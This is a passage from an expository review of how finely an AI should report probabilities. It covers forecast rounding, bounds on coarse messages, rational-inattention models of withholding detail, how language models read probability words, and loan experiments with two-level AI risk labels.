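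Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of categories at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. It averaged 6.1 across questions and was above seven for 42 percent of them. For individual superforecasters it averaged 11.3. An hour of training and working in a team were each associated with a higher number, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. The researchers acknowledge that the number depends partly on sample size, because a small loss is easier to detect in someone who has made more forecasts.

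### The arithmetic of equal categories

A simple model shows how quickly the loss should shrink. Suppose that beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that a message names one of B equal categories. Each category has width 1/B, and the mean of the beliefs in it is its midpoint. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is its width squared, divided by 12, so the squared-error loss is

1/(12B²)

All B messages are equally likely, so the rate is log₂ B bits. If the forecaster is calibrated, the expected Brier score before rounding is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. Rounding raises the score by 1/(2B²) of its original value.

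| Categories | Rate in bits | Added squared error | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 2.81 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| 101 | 6.66 | 0.000008 | 0.005% |

Doubling the number of categories takes one more bit and removes three-quarters of the loss from rounding. Going from seven categories to 101 takes almost four more bits and can improve the score by only about 1 percent.

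The last column is close to the mean losses of the untrained forecasters (15.0, 5.9 and 0.5 percent), though partly by luck, since the model assumes calibration. It is far from the losses of the superforecasters, who could often justify forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent. Such forecasts are also why the official scale did better than seven equal categories, because rounding damages them most and the scale's narrow categories at the ends reduce that loss. If beliefs were evenly spread, the official scale would lose 0.0033, almost twice as much as equal categories. Friedman and colleagues note that a majority of forecasts lose more under the official scale than under equal categories, even though the average loss is smaller.

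Some of the measured loss comes from rounding to the categories' midpoints rather than from the categories themselves. A calibrated forecaster who only ever says 2 or 98 percent needs two words, provided that readers know which number each word stands for. Rounding those forecasts to 25 and 75 percent would raise the forecaster's expected squared error by 270 percent. In general, rounding to a midpoint adds squared error equal to the variance of the forecasts within the category plus the squared distance from their mean to the midpoint. A sender can remove the second part by telling readers the mean. Friedman and colleagues repeated their analysis using each category's average forecast instead of its midpoint, and their findings held.

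Rounding is disputed as a test of precision for other reasons too. In a small set of forecasts, it can improve the score by chance, as when 75 percent becomes 77 and the event happens. Equal-width categories also place 96 percent and 99.99 percent close together, although the odds are 24 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. An alternative test adds random noise to the logarithm of the odds and measures how much noise it takes to worsen the score. With hundreds of thousands of forecasts, the effects of chance should largely cancel out, but the choice of scale still matters, as the gap between the two seven-word scales shows.

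### What one more message can add

The formula 1/(12B²) measures squared error, which may have little to do with what the reader must decide. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, prove a limit that applies to any decision. They consider a sender who may use only k different messages, like a loan officer who has to summarize an investigation using the bank's fixed list of grades. Allowing one more message raises the sender's expected payoff by at most

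2/(k − 1) × the payoff attainable with k messages

A third message can add up to 200 percent, a fourth up to 100 percent, an eighth up to 33 percent and a 102nd up to 2 percent.

The bound has a short proof when no payoff is negative. Suppose the sender uses k + 1 messages optimally. Each message contributes its frequency times the average payoff when it is sent, and the two smallest contributions make up at most 2/(k + 1) of the total. Merging those two messages loses at most what they contributed. The sender can therefore keep at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the payoff with k messages, which rearranges to the bound.

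The bound holds even if merging two messages destroys all their value, so it is usually far above the real gain. The formula also uses the total expected payoff, measured from zero, rather than the improvement over sending no message. The model assumes a finite number of possible states, a prior belief that sender and reader share, and a sender who commits to a rule for choosing messages before learning the state. It also assumes that the reader knows the rule and updates correctly. The sender and reader may want different things, but where their interests coincide, the bound applies to the reader's payoff too.

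An extra message can add more than the one before it, even though the limit on what it can add shrinks with each message. Aybas and Turkel solve a class of problems in which the reader keeps to a safe default unless one of several risky options looks promising enough, and the sender gains whenever the reader leaves the default. In these problems, extra messages add less and less until one makes the default unnecessary, and the sender's payoff can then jump. A single reader with two actions never needs a third message, so the three-group label in the software example was useful only because it had to serve two readers with different thresholds.

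### When people choose between words and numbers

Nobody in the Good Judgment Project had to forecast in words, so Friedman and colleagues accept that their study is not a true experiment. They argue that an analyst must already have a rough probability in mind to pick a word. This doesn't account for the possibility that choosing from a set of words, rather than giving a number, could change the judgment itself.

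*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reported experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about foreign policy were true. A random half chose from seven words, and the rest gave percentages. When both kinds of answer were converted to a common scale, the professionals' Brier scores were 14 percent worse with numbers than with words. Other ways of converting the words reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 percent. People using numbers gave more extreme answers, and the scores of the least accurate participants worsened most. Among those who scored better than the median, the difference was not statistically significant.

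Having fewer words to choose from may restrain an overconfident person, but later evidence makes this less certain. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed 63,130 estimates that 1,894 officials gave in surveys between 2015 and 2023. Statements they called 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. A random subset of answers used words instead of numbers, which made no meaningful difference to the results. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence did improve the average Brier score, from 0.291 to 0.274.

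The other 2017 experiment tested how readers respond to risks described in words or in percentages. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces, and rated their support from 1 to 7. Percentages lowered the online participants' support by 0.45 points on average, despite a common worry that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage rash action. In a group of 199 officials who saw only the hostage rescue, support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting to gather more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. In the other group of officials, the average effect on support across all three stories was close to zero.

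The fall in support might reflect greater care, but the words and numbers may also have conveyed different risks. In the rescue story, civilian casualties were "unlikely" in one version and had a 35 percent chance in the other. People usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent, according to a review of earlier research that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used to check their other experiment. The numerical version also put the chance that the hostages were at the site at 65 percent, and the chance of retrieving them alive if they were there at 80 percent. A reader can multiply these to get a 52 percent chance of retrieving them alive, which is hard to do with "likely" and "very likely."

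### Probability words from language models

The same ambiguity affects an AI that reports its beliefs in words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17 to 89 percent. They also take the word to mean a higher probability when the event is more common, or when it is equally common but has more severe consequences. "A possible data loss" may therefore sound more probable than "a possible typo," even if the AI assigns both the same probability.

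Language models rank these words in roughly the same order as people do but assign them different values. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions and compared the answers with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models' average for "possible" was about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people, and their values for most other words were also somewhat high. If a model chooses words by the same scale, readers will tend to infer a lower probability than the model estimated, which is the more dangerous error when the word describes the chance of a failure. Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn numbers into words and back. The leading models were fairly consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

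This experiment tests how models interpret words, which is only indirect evidence of how people respond to words that models write. One remedy is to choose words based on how people interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to hedging phrases using the average values that people gave to 35 expressions. However, individual readers still interpret the same phrase very differently. Writing "unlikely (20 percent)" avoids this problem and adds almost no reading time. Friedman and colleagues also recommend adding numbers to the words.

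### How finely to round an AI's probabilities

People have long objected to fine-grained probabilities. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from an intelligence textbook about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction." By contrast, *AlphaBet* (2026) includes a prompt that tells AI forecasters to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 because "this precision is where forecasting skill lives." That is an instruction, not a finding, and the rounding results for human forecasters don't establish whether such precision improves models' forecasts.

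The closest evidence is about models' confidence in their answers to questions with known solutions. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to report their confidence from 0 to 100 on tests of knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up at least 78 percent of its reports. The entropy of the reports was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, less than that of a scale of seven words used equally often. The most common values were also unreliable. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those.

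When Dai and Wang then changed the scale, every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more efficiently on a 0 to 20 scale than on a 0 to 100 scale, although the gain was sometimes small. GPT-5.2's efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information. A 0 to 5 scale was the worst for every model. Asking a model to answer on a different scale can change its answer, as it did for the people in the 2017 experiment, so these results don't show how much accuracy a finished forecast would lose by rounding.

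A scale from 0 to 20 has steps of five percentage points, and about three-quarters of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were already multiples of five. If beliefs are spread evenly, rounding to those steps adds almost no squared error. But it also turns both 1 percent and 2 percent into zero, so a reader whose decision threshold lies between them loses the information needed to decide.

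## An inattentive reader who learns more from less

Rounding an accurate forecast can save effort, but it can't improve the decision of someone who would have read and used all of it. Many readers skip things, though, and they may decide better after a short message than a long one, even if they reason perfectly about what they take in.

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning sender who cares only about the quality of the reader's decision. The reader also cares about the effort of processing the message, and may ignore any part of it. In this model of *rational inattention*, the reader knows what information is available, absorbs whatever is worth the effort and draws correct conclusions from it. Coarse messages can also help people who draw the wrong conclusions from detailed ones, but that is a different effect.

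### What the reader may ignore

A *garbling* of a message is anything that someone could produce from the message alone. Merging two categories is a garbling, and so is misreading one message in ten at random. Message P ranks above message Q in *Blackwell's ordering* if Q is a garbling of P. The statistician David Blackwell proved that, if reading takes no effort, Q is a garbling of P exactly when every reader expects to do at least as well with P as with Q, whatever decision they face.

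In the software example, A's label and B's label are both garblings of the AI's probability, but neither is a garbling of the other. The ordering therefore doesn't rank them, and reader A does better with one while reader B does better with the other.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei model inattention as the reader's choice of a garbling, a version of the message that may lose some of its information. The sender first commits to a rule for choosing messages, which limits how much the reader can learn. The reader then chooses a garbling, weighing the quality of the decision against the effort of paying attention. Extra detail gives the reader more garblings to choose from, and some of them may save effort but lead to a worse decision. A judge who keeps evidence from a jury may face the same problem. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) cites work by Lester, Persico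 and Visschers in which jurors choose which admitted evidence to examine, with effort, and excluding some evidence can reduce sentencing errors.

### One issue or several

The main theorem of the 2020 paper is that full disclosure is best for every decision and every kind of attention cost if and only if there is a single issue, meaning two possible states of the world. With three or more states, the sender does better for some decisions by withholding some information.

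With two states, a belief is one number, the probability of one of them. Information can only help the reader tell the two states apart, so the reader chooses only how much to learn. Withholding information can't redirect attention to something more useful because there is nothing else to learn. With three states, a belief consists of two independent numbers, and the reader also chooses what to learn about. For example, if a release could go well, fail slightly or fail badly, the reader can study whether it will fail or how bad a failure would be, and may prefer the question that matters less.

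The theorem assumes that the sender can reveal the true state. An AI that has only a probability can at most disclose its belief, so its possible beliefs take the place of the states. The software example has four possible beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that showing an inattentive reader the exact probability is best, even though every change is either faulty or sound.

### A teacher and a student

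In the 2022 paper's three-state example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the right answer to each question is false (−1), uncertain (0) or true (1). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the squared difference from the right answer, so the best answer is the average of the three values, weighted by the probability the student assigns to each. The student's effort is κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after studying, where κ (kappa) sets how much effort attention takes. The teacher wants the lowest expected error and ignores the student's effort.

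If the student treats two messages as one, the expected error rises in proportion to the square of the difference between the two answers. The effort falls in proportion to κ times the squared distance between the two beliefs, and the factor of proportion is the same. So the student keeps the messages apart only if

change in action ≥ √κ × distance between the beliefs

Lipnowski and colleagues order the messages by the answers they lead to and prove that if every neighboring pair passes this test, the student gives full attention to the whole set. They also show that the teacher needs no more messages than there are states.

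A belief here is a list of three probabilities, for −1, 0 and 1. Certainty of 0 is (0, 1, 0) and certainty of 1 is (0, 0, 1), which are √2 apart. Telling them apart changes the student's answer by 1, so it is worth the effort only if 1 ≥ √κ × √2, or κ ≤ 1/2. Certainty of −1 is also √2 from certainty of 1, but telling these two apart changes the answer by 2, so it is worth the effort up to κ = 2.

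Suppose the three right answers are equally common and κ = 1. If the teacher reveals everything, the student learns only which way each question leans. The student groups half of the uncertain questions with the false ones and half with the true ones, and answers −2/3 for the first group and 2/3 for the second. The mean squared error is 2/9, or 0.222.

Now suppose the teacher says only "false" or "not false." The student answers −1 to the false questions and 1/2 to the others. The change in action is 1.5 and the distance between the two beliefs is 1.22, so the student is fully attentive. The error falls to 1/6, or 0.167. Under full disclosure the student could have learned exactly this, but found a less demanding way to separate true from false. The shorter message removes that option, so the student can learn whether a question leans true or false only by learning exactly which answers are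 false.

### When to downplay and when to exaggerate

The teacher *downplays* by sometimes calling a true or false answer uncertain, and *exaggerates* by calling an uncertain answer true or false. With equally common answers, the best policy changes as attention becomes more costly:

- Up to κ = 1/2, the teacher reveals everything.
- From 1/2 to 6/7, the teacher downplays, just often enough to keep the student's full attention.
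- From 6/7 to 3/2, the teacher exaggerates every uncertain answer in the same direction, which produces the "false" and "not false" messages.
- From 3/2 to 2, the teacher exaggerates some uncertain answers in each direction.
- Above 2, no message holds the student's attention.

The cut-offs at 6/7 and 3/2 depend on how common each answer is, while those at 1/2 and 2 do not.

Downplaying makes the middle message less certain, which brings it closer to the other two beliefs and makes it easier to take in. When the student hears "true" or "false", the answer is always right, so every mistake comes from the middle message, and these mistakes are large but rare. As attention takes more effort, the teacher has to downplay more often to keep it, until large mistakes become too common. Exaggeration then works better because its mistakes are smaller, though more frequent.

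The table gives the mean squared error for four students and four messages. The downplaying message presents one in eight true answers and one in eight false answers as uncertain. The exaggerating message presents one in five uncertain answers as false and the rest as true.

| Student's κ | Everything | Downplaying | "False" or "not false" | Exaggerating both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.204 |
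| 0.68 | 0.222 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.204 |
| 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.326 | 0.167 | 0.204 |
| 1.78 | 0.222 | 0.326 | 0.667 | 0.204 |

Each of the four messages is best for one of the students. The gain over full disclosure is largest for the student at 0.68, whose error falls by more than 60 percent, and small for the student at 1.78.

### When the effort is in reading the message

The student's effort goes into learning about the world, as when someone works through data. *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) considers a reader who spends effort deciphering the sender's message, which is closer to reading an AI's report. That effort is proportional to the mutual information between the message and what the reader takes from it. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) points out that the reader therefore also spends effort following any random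 variation in the message, even if it reveals nothing about the facts.

The reader chooses whether to act, and the stakes of a case are how much better the right choice is than the wrong one. A sender who shares the reader's aims should merge medium-stakes cases with high-stakes ones and fully reveal low-stakes ones. Bloedel puts this advice in plain language in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*: the sender should give a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise let readers learn for themselves.

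For example, suppose that acting is equally likely to yield ±0.5, ±2 or ±6, that not acting yields 0, and that each unit of information (1.44 bits) takes the reader effort equivalent to a loss of 1. For a message with average stakes x, a reader who takes this effort into account will choose wrongly with probability 1/(1 + eˣ), so the expected loss from wrong choices is x/(1 + eˣ).

| Message | Average loss |
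|---|---|
| The right action and the exact stakes | 0.147 |
| The right action, and whether the stakes are 0.5 or higher | 0.111 |
| The right action only | 0.157 |

When the reader can see the exact stakes, they get 12 percent of the cases worth 2 wrong and only 0.2 percent of those worth 6. Merging these cases gives them average stakes of 4, and the reader gets 1.8 percent of both wrong. Avoiding most of the medium mistakes outweighs making a few more of the largest ones. Adding the cases worth 0.5 undoes this gain because it lowers the average stakes to 2.83. The reader then takes less care over every recommendation and gets 5.6 percent wrong, including cases worth 6. Bloedel and Segal likewise find that a sender can't rely on a bare recommendation, because the reader would sometimes ignore it.

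In Bloedel and Segal's model, full disclosure is always best when there are only two states, as in the 2020 theorem of Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei. Bloedel and Segal add that it is also best whenever the reader has a fixed capacity for information, as Sims assumed in his original theory. Such a reader saves no effort by being less attentive and wants the same thing as the sender. Withholding information helps only if it can make the reader more attentive.

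Experiments suggest that attention often responds this way. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed tasks in which the reward for a correct answer varied. In one, people saw 100 balls and guessed whether 49 or 51 were red. They were right 67 percent of the time when a correct answer earned a 5 percent chance of a prize, and 75 percent of the time when it earned a 95 percent chance. A fixed capacity for attention also failed to explain how people recognized shapes and counted balls, but there was no strong evidence against it when people judged the size of an angle. Before leaving anything out, a sender would need to know whether its readers could do better by trying harder.

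### The sender has to know the reader

The table of students shows how much can go wrong if the teacher misjudges κ. "False" or "not false" is the best of the four messages at κ = 1. At κ = 1.78, the student ignores it and has an error of 0.667, three times the error under full disclosure. At κ = 0.40, the student would have learned everything, so the short message only does harm. The teacher also has to know how the exam is marked. If it gave marks only for recognizing uncertain answers, merging uncertain answers with true ones would hide what the student needed.

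People's attention costs are hard to describe, even in the laboratory. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory predicts, but not in the way that a cost based on Shannon's entropy implies. A more flexible cost, under which some states are harder to tell apart than others, fit better. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026), which studies what a platform should disclose to users who choose imperfectly, notes that the right amount to withhold may depend on how rational the user is, which may be hard to find out. In Dall'Ara (2024), *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the costs and benefits of attention can be known only to the reader. In that paper's applications, the sender's best strategy involves censoring favorable states.

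A sender can also measure what readers do with information without working out why. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) uses cases that some people judged with extra information, such as a model's prediction, and others judged without it, to estimate how much the information reduces errors in each kind of case. The system then shows the information where the estimated gain is positive and largest, up to a limit on how often it may do so. In two user studies, this policy did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the information, though its advantage varied between tasks. The method doesn't require a theory of attention, but it does require data on people's errors, and it learns what suits the average reader. It also chooses only whether to show the information, so it can't test whether a shorter version would be better.

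### Withholding for the reader's own good

Lipnowski and colleagues list "paternalistic information design" among the 2022 paper's keywords, and the term fits this example. At κ = 1, the student's error and effort under full disclosure are both 0.222, for a total of 0.444. With the short message, error falls to 0.167 but effort rises to 0.333, for a total of 0.5. The student, who counts both, is worse off. A short message can never leave a reader better off by this measure, because a reader who gets everything can always choose to absorb only what the short message would have conveyed.

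So to justify withholding information, the sender needs a reason to give the reader's effort less weight than the reader does. A teacher might argue that students undervalue what they learn. The argument is stronger when mistakes harm other people. An engineer who skims a risk report saves their own time, but the software's users suffer if it fails. When the consequences fall only on the reader, the sender has little reason to overrule them.

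### Exaggeration and honesty

Calling an uncertain answer "true" deceives nobody in the model, though it sounds like a lie, because the student knows the teacher's rule and interprets the word accordingly. Real readers may take the word literally, but better wording can remove part of the problem. Between κ = 6/7 and 3/2, the best message puts each answer in one of two fixed categories, and "not false" accurately describes the one that includes the uncertain answers. Downplaying is harder to describe accurately because it randomly treats identical cases differently. For the downplaying message in the table, the teacher could truthfully replace "uncertain" with "80 percent likely to be uncertain." If the teacher may use only fixed, true categories, the lowest error the student at 0.68 can achieve is 0.167 instead of about 0.08. This restriction removes more than half of the gain from withholding,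 but not all of it.

The sender must also keep to the announced rule. Bloedel and Segal show that a well-meaning sender who has not committed to a rule will be tempted to overstate each case to get the reader's attention. Readers then discount what they hear, and the sender can tell them, at most, which action is better. Publishing a fixed definition of each label would guard against this.

Even true categories can mislead readers who don't know what the sender has left out. Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, paid 149 freelance writers to summarize scientific research, with a bonus for informing readers, for getting them to click for more, or for writing something that seemed likely to spread. Writers given the bonuses for clicks or spread included less accurate information than those paid to inform, but made no more errors. People who saw only their summaries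 scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the research. Those who saw the summaries written for clicks were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended acting on the findings. UC San Diego Today's *Missing Information Can Misinform* gives the example of a broccoli compound that slowed the growth of cancer cells in mice. Without the words "in mice," the sentence is still true but sounds far more relevant to people. Unlike the teacher, these writers were competing for attention, but their readers didn't allow for omissions as the student does.

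### Letting the reader ask for more

The theorem's gain from withholding disappears if the full answers are as easy to reach as the short ones, because the sender has then withheld nothing. This is a problem for an obvious reply to all these objections, which is to send the short message and provide the rest on request. At κ = 1, a student who plans ahead will skip the short version and use the full one as before, with an error of 0.222.

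The result is different if the student reads the short version before deciding whether to ask. After "not false," the student only has to learn whether the answer is uncertain or true, which is worth the effort only up to κ = 1/2. So the student at κ = 1 doesn't ask, and the error stays at 0.167, while the student at 0.40 asks and learns everything. Optional detail then protects the attentive student from the harm in the table and keeps the gain for the less attentive one. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková (2018) proves something similar for a sender whose reader can gather more information with effort. The sender always has a best message that leaves the reader with no wish to look further.

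Withholding can also fail when the reader has another source. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) considers two senders and a reader for whom attention takes so much effort that it is best to learn from only one of them. If either sender withholds too much, the reader can turn to the other. Competition can therefore push senders to provide as much information as the reader would choose given the effort of learning it, which is the student's ideal rather than the teacher's.

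In Serra-Garcia's experiments, only 20 percent of readers clicked for more information after summaries written to inform, and 25 percent after those written to attract clicks. Those who clicked learned considerably more, but most readers knew only what was in the summary. People may give more weight to information they request. Giacchetta and colleagues found signs that participants followed a model's prediction less closely when the system showed it automatically than when they had asked to see it.

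## Loan decisions with a full or a two-level AI risk score

An inattentive reader skips part of a message but draws correct conclusions from the rest, while other readers take in everything but give it the wrong weight. For example, a loan officer may see an AI's estimate that an applicant will probably repay, but trust their own doubts too much and refuse the loan. Merging scores into categories can prevent some of these mistakes, even though it gives the officer less information.

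American mortgage lenders already use such categories. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, run software that sorts applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer." In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) worked out where to set the boundaries between categories and tested their answer on about 150 loan specialists. "Calibrated" in the title means that the boundaries are chosen carefully.

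### How a label can prevent a wrong override

Suppose a loan officer earns the same bonus for approving a loan that the applicant repays as for refusing one that the applicant would not repay. The officer should then approve a loan when the chance of repayment is above 50 percent. The AI gives each applicant a calibrated repayment probability of 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and these four scores are equally common. The officer also estimates the chance of repayment from the application, but this estimate adds nothing because the AI has already used everything in the application. The best policy is to approve at 60 and 80 and refuse at 20 and 40, which is right 70 percent of the time.

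Instead, the officer averages the AI's score with their own estimate. If that estimate is 35 percent, a score of 60 produces a belief of 47.5 percent, so the officer wrongly refuses the loan. A score of 80 produces a belief of 57.5 percent, so the officer approves it. The mistake at 60 lowers the officer's accuracy to 65 percent.

If the officer learns only whether the score is above 50, every decision matches the best policy. Scores above 50 average 70, so a "yes" produces a belief of 52.5, and the officer approves the loan at both 60 and 80. Scores that get a "no" average 30, and the officer refuses. The label works because it groups scores of 60, where the officer would have overridden the AI after seeing the exact score, with scores of 80, where the two agree.

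The same label leads to worse decisions than the exact score when the officer's own view is stronger. If the officer's estimate is 25 percent, a "yes" raises it to only 47.5 percent, so the officer refuses everyone, including applicants with a score of 80, whom they would have approved after seeing the exact score. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for four estimates and four messages.

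| Officer's own estimate | Exact score | Cut at 30 | Cut at 50 | Cut at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 35 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 65 | 65 | 65 | 70 | 50 |
| 75 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 |

Compared with the exact score, the cut at 50 gains 5 points in the middle rows and loses 15 in the outer ones, so it does better overall only if the officer holds one of the milder views in more than three-quarters of cases.

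### Where to put the cut

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the sender knows the reader's own estimate and the reader misjudges the evidence, the best message has two levels and is always better than the exact score. For example, suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the officer's own estimate is 20. When shown exact scores, this officer approves only loans that score above 80. A "yes" for every score above 60 has an average of 80, which is just enough for the officer to approve. With the cutoff at 60, the officer no longer wrongly rejects loans between 60 and 80, and the only remaining mistakes are between 50 and 60.

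A sender rarely knows what each reader thinks of each case. When all readers must get the same cutoff, Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend the score at which someone relying on the AI alone would change their action. With equal bonuses, this is a 50 percent chance of repayment. If a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, it would be 80 percent.

This rule is approximate for two reasons. First, moving the cut changes what a "yes" means, and therefore who follows it. The officer with an estimate of 20 ignores a "yes" when the cut is at 50 but follows it when the cut is at 60. If many readers are close to switching in this way, the best cut may be some distance from the recommended one. Second, a label affects only the decisions of people who follow it. If they tend to hold different evidence from everyone else, the best cut for them will also differ. This second problem disappears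 when readers have no useful information beyond the AI's.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the distance between the recommended cut and the best one is at most a constant times the size of these effects. They don't give a value for the constant, although in their simulations the best cut was usually at or near the recommended one. The proof also covers only comparisons among two-level messages. Whether the best of them beats the exact score depends on how people actually behave.

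### The experiment

The participants had worked with loans for an average of 12 years. Each judged ten practice applications and then 50 more, ten in each of five conditions. The applications were real ones from Home Credit, an international lender, which also supplied the repayment records. In every condition, participants saw the applicant's income, time in employment, credit scores and a few other facts. In one condition they saw nothing from the AI, and in another they saw its exact score. In the other three, they saw only whether the score was above a threshold, which was 30, 50 or 70 depending on the condition. They also received a description of the AI's accuracy and earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

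| Message from the AI | Correct decisions | Difference from the 50 cut on the same applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | −5.7 points |
| Exact score | 69.8% | −2.9 points |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% | −4.0 points |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% | – |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% | −5.8 points |

People decided correctly 4 percentage points more often with the two-level label, cut at 50, than with the exact score, and 6 points more often than with no AI. Approving everyone would have been right 66 percent of the time, and following the AI's score 82 percent. Dreyfuss and Hoong say in their introduction that the label closed 40 percent of the gap between accuracy with the exact score and that 82 percent, but the figures in the table give about a third. The label's advantage over the exact score shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications appeared in each condition.

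The labels at 30 and 70 had the same wording as the one at 50, so simple wording can't explain the gain. When specialists saw exact scores, they gave their own impressions too much weight. With the 50 label, they generally followed the AI as long as their own estimate was between about 40 and 90 percent. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused.

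The specialists also took about 3 seconds (7 percent) less per application with the 50 label than with the exact score. When they chose their own assistance at the end, 69 of the 149 chose the exact score, 45 a two-level signal and 35 no AI at all, so over half preferred less than the full score. Their choices often did not match what had helped them most. Of those who had done best with a two-level signal, only 31 percent chose one, while half chose the exact score. Many also wanted a cutoff above 50, which may reflect training that rewards picking out clearly good applicants.

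Specialists differed in how they used the AI, so choosing the cut for each person might help further. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated each person's habits from their decisions and simulated how they would judge 1,000 other applications. In the simulation, 55 percent of the specialists did best with the cut at 50, 30 percent with the cut at 70 and 15 percent with the cut at 30. Giving everyone their best cut raised simulated accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. This gain is a prediction rather than an experimental result. It relies on decisions for which the researchers also knew the person's own estimate, and there were fewer than ten of these per person in each condition.

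### When the specialist has other evidence

The main limitation of the experiment is that the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. The AI had used every fact on the form, and the specialists' impressions did not improve on its score. They would have done better still by approving every applicant above 50, as the AI would if it made the decisions itself. Dreyfuss and Hoong have in mind settings where a person must decide anyway, for instance because the lender is legally liable.

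People are often involved in a decision because they may know something the AI doesn't, and a two-level label can hide the information they need to use that knowledge. Suppose a loan officer learns in an interview that the applicant has just lost their job, which divides the odds of repayment by four. If the AI's score was 55 percent, the probability of repayment falls to 23 percent and the officer should refuse. If the score was 95 percent, it falls to 83 percent and the officer should approve. The label is "yes" in both cases, so the officer can't tell from it whether to refuse or approve.

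Private evidence changes the reader's threshold. An officer who knows about the lost job should approve only if the AI's score is above 80, while one with equally strong favorable evidence should approve at any score above 20. An officer whose evidence varies is therefore like a group of readers with different thresholds, and no single cutoff works for every threshold.

Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, gives a general condition under which coarsening can fully correct for a reader's bias. The categories must be *safe*, meaning that the reader takes the best action despite the bias, and *lossless*, meaning that the categories preserve the full value of the information. In the first example, the cut at 50 was safe and lossless for an officer with an estimate of 35, but it is no longer lossless for the officer who has held an interview. Braghieri also shows that bias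 is hardest to correct in the decisions where information would be worth most to an unbiased reader.

A fact-checking experiment, where people did add something to the AI, had a different result from the loan experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had members of the public judge whether statements were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. They measured how often people were right at each probability and found that the curve bends upward, so people shown two different probabilities are right more often, on average, than people shown only the average of the two. Merging probabilities therefore reduces accuracy, and the best policy for any case left to people was to show them the exact probability. A three-level signal did about as well in a follow-up test.

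The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this assumption fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence, as in the loan experiment. The two studies' opposite results show that a finding from loan files shouldn't be treated as a general rule, but they don't prove that private evidence caused the difference, because the studies also differ in their tasks and participants.

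Agarwal and colleagues also found that it was best to let the AI decide alone in the cases where it was confident. In the remaining cases, its probabilities barely improved people's accuracy. When the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, even the best division of work between people and the AI was barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

### Calibrated confidence can mislead a reader with private evidence

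Showing the exact probability isn't always enough either. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider a reader who combines the AI's confidence with their own. They assume that a rational reader who would approve a loan would also approve it if either confidence were higher. They prove that in some situations every policy that fits this assumption falls short of the best one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the reader's own confidence is informative.

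The invented numbers below show how this can happen. The four combinations are equally common, and each entry is the share of applicants who repay.

| AI's probability | Officer is doubtful | Officer is confident |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI is calibrated, because the rows average 40 and 60 percent. The officer's confidence is also informative, because 55 percent of applicants repay when the officer is confident and 45 percent when the officer is doubtful. But the best policy is to approve when either the AI's score or the officer's confidence is favorable but not both, which is right 75 percent of the time. An officer who approves in those two cases would naturally also approve when both are favorable. Approving whenever at least one is favorable is right 70 percent of the time, which is the best result available to someone who treats higher confidence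 as better news.

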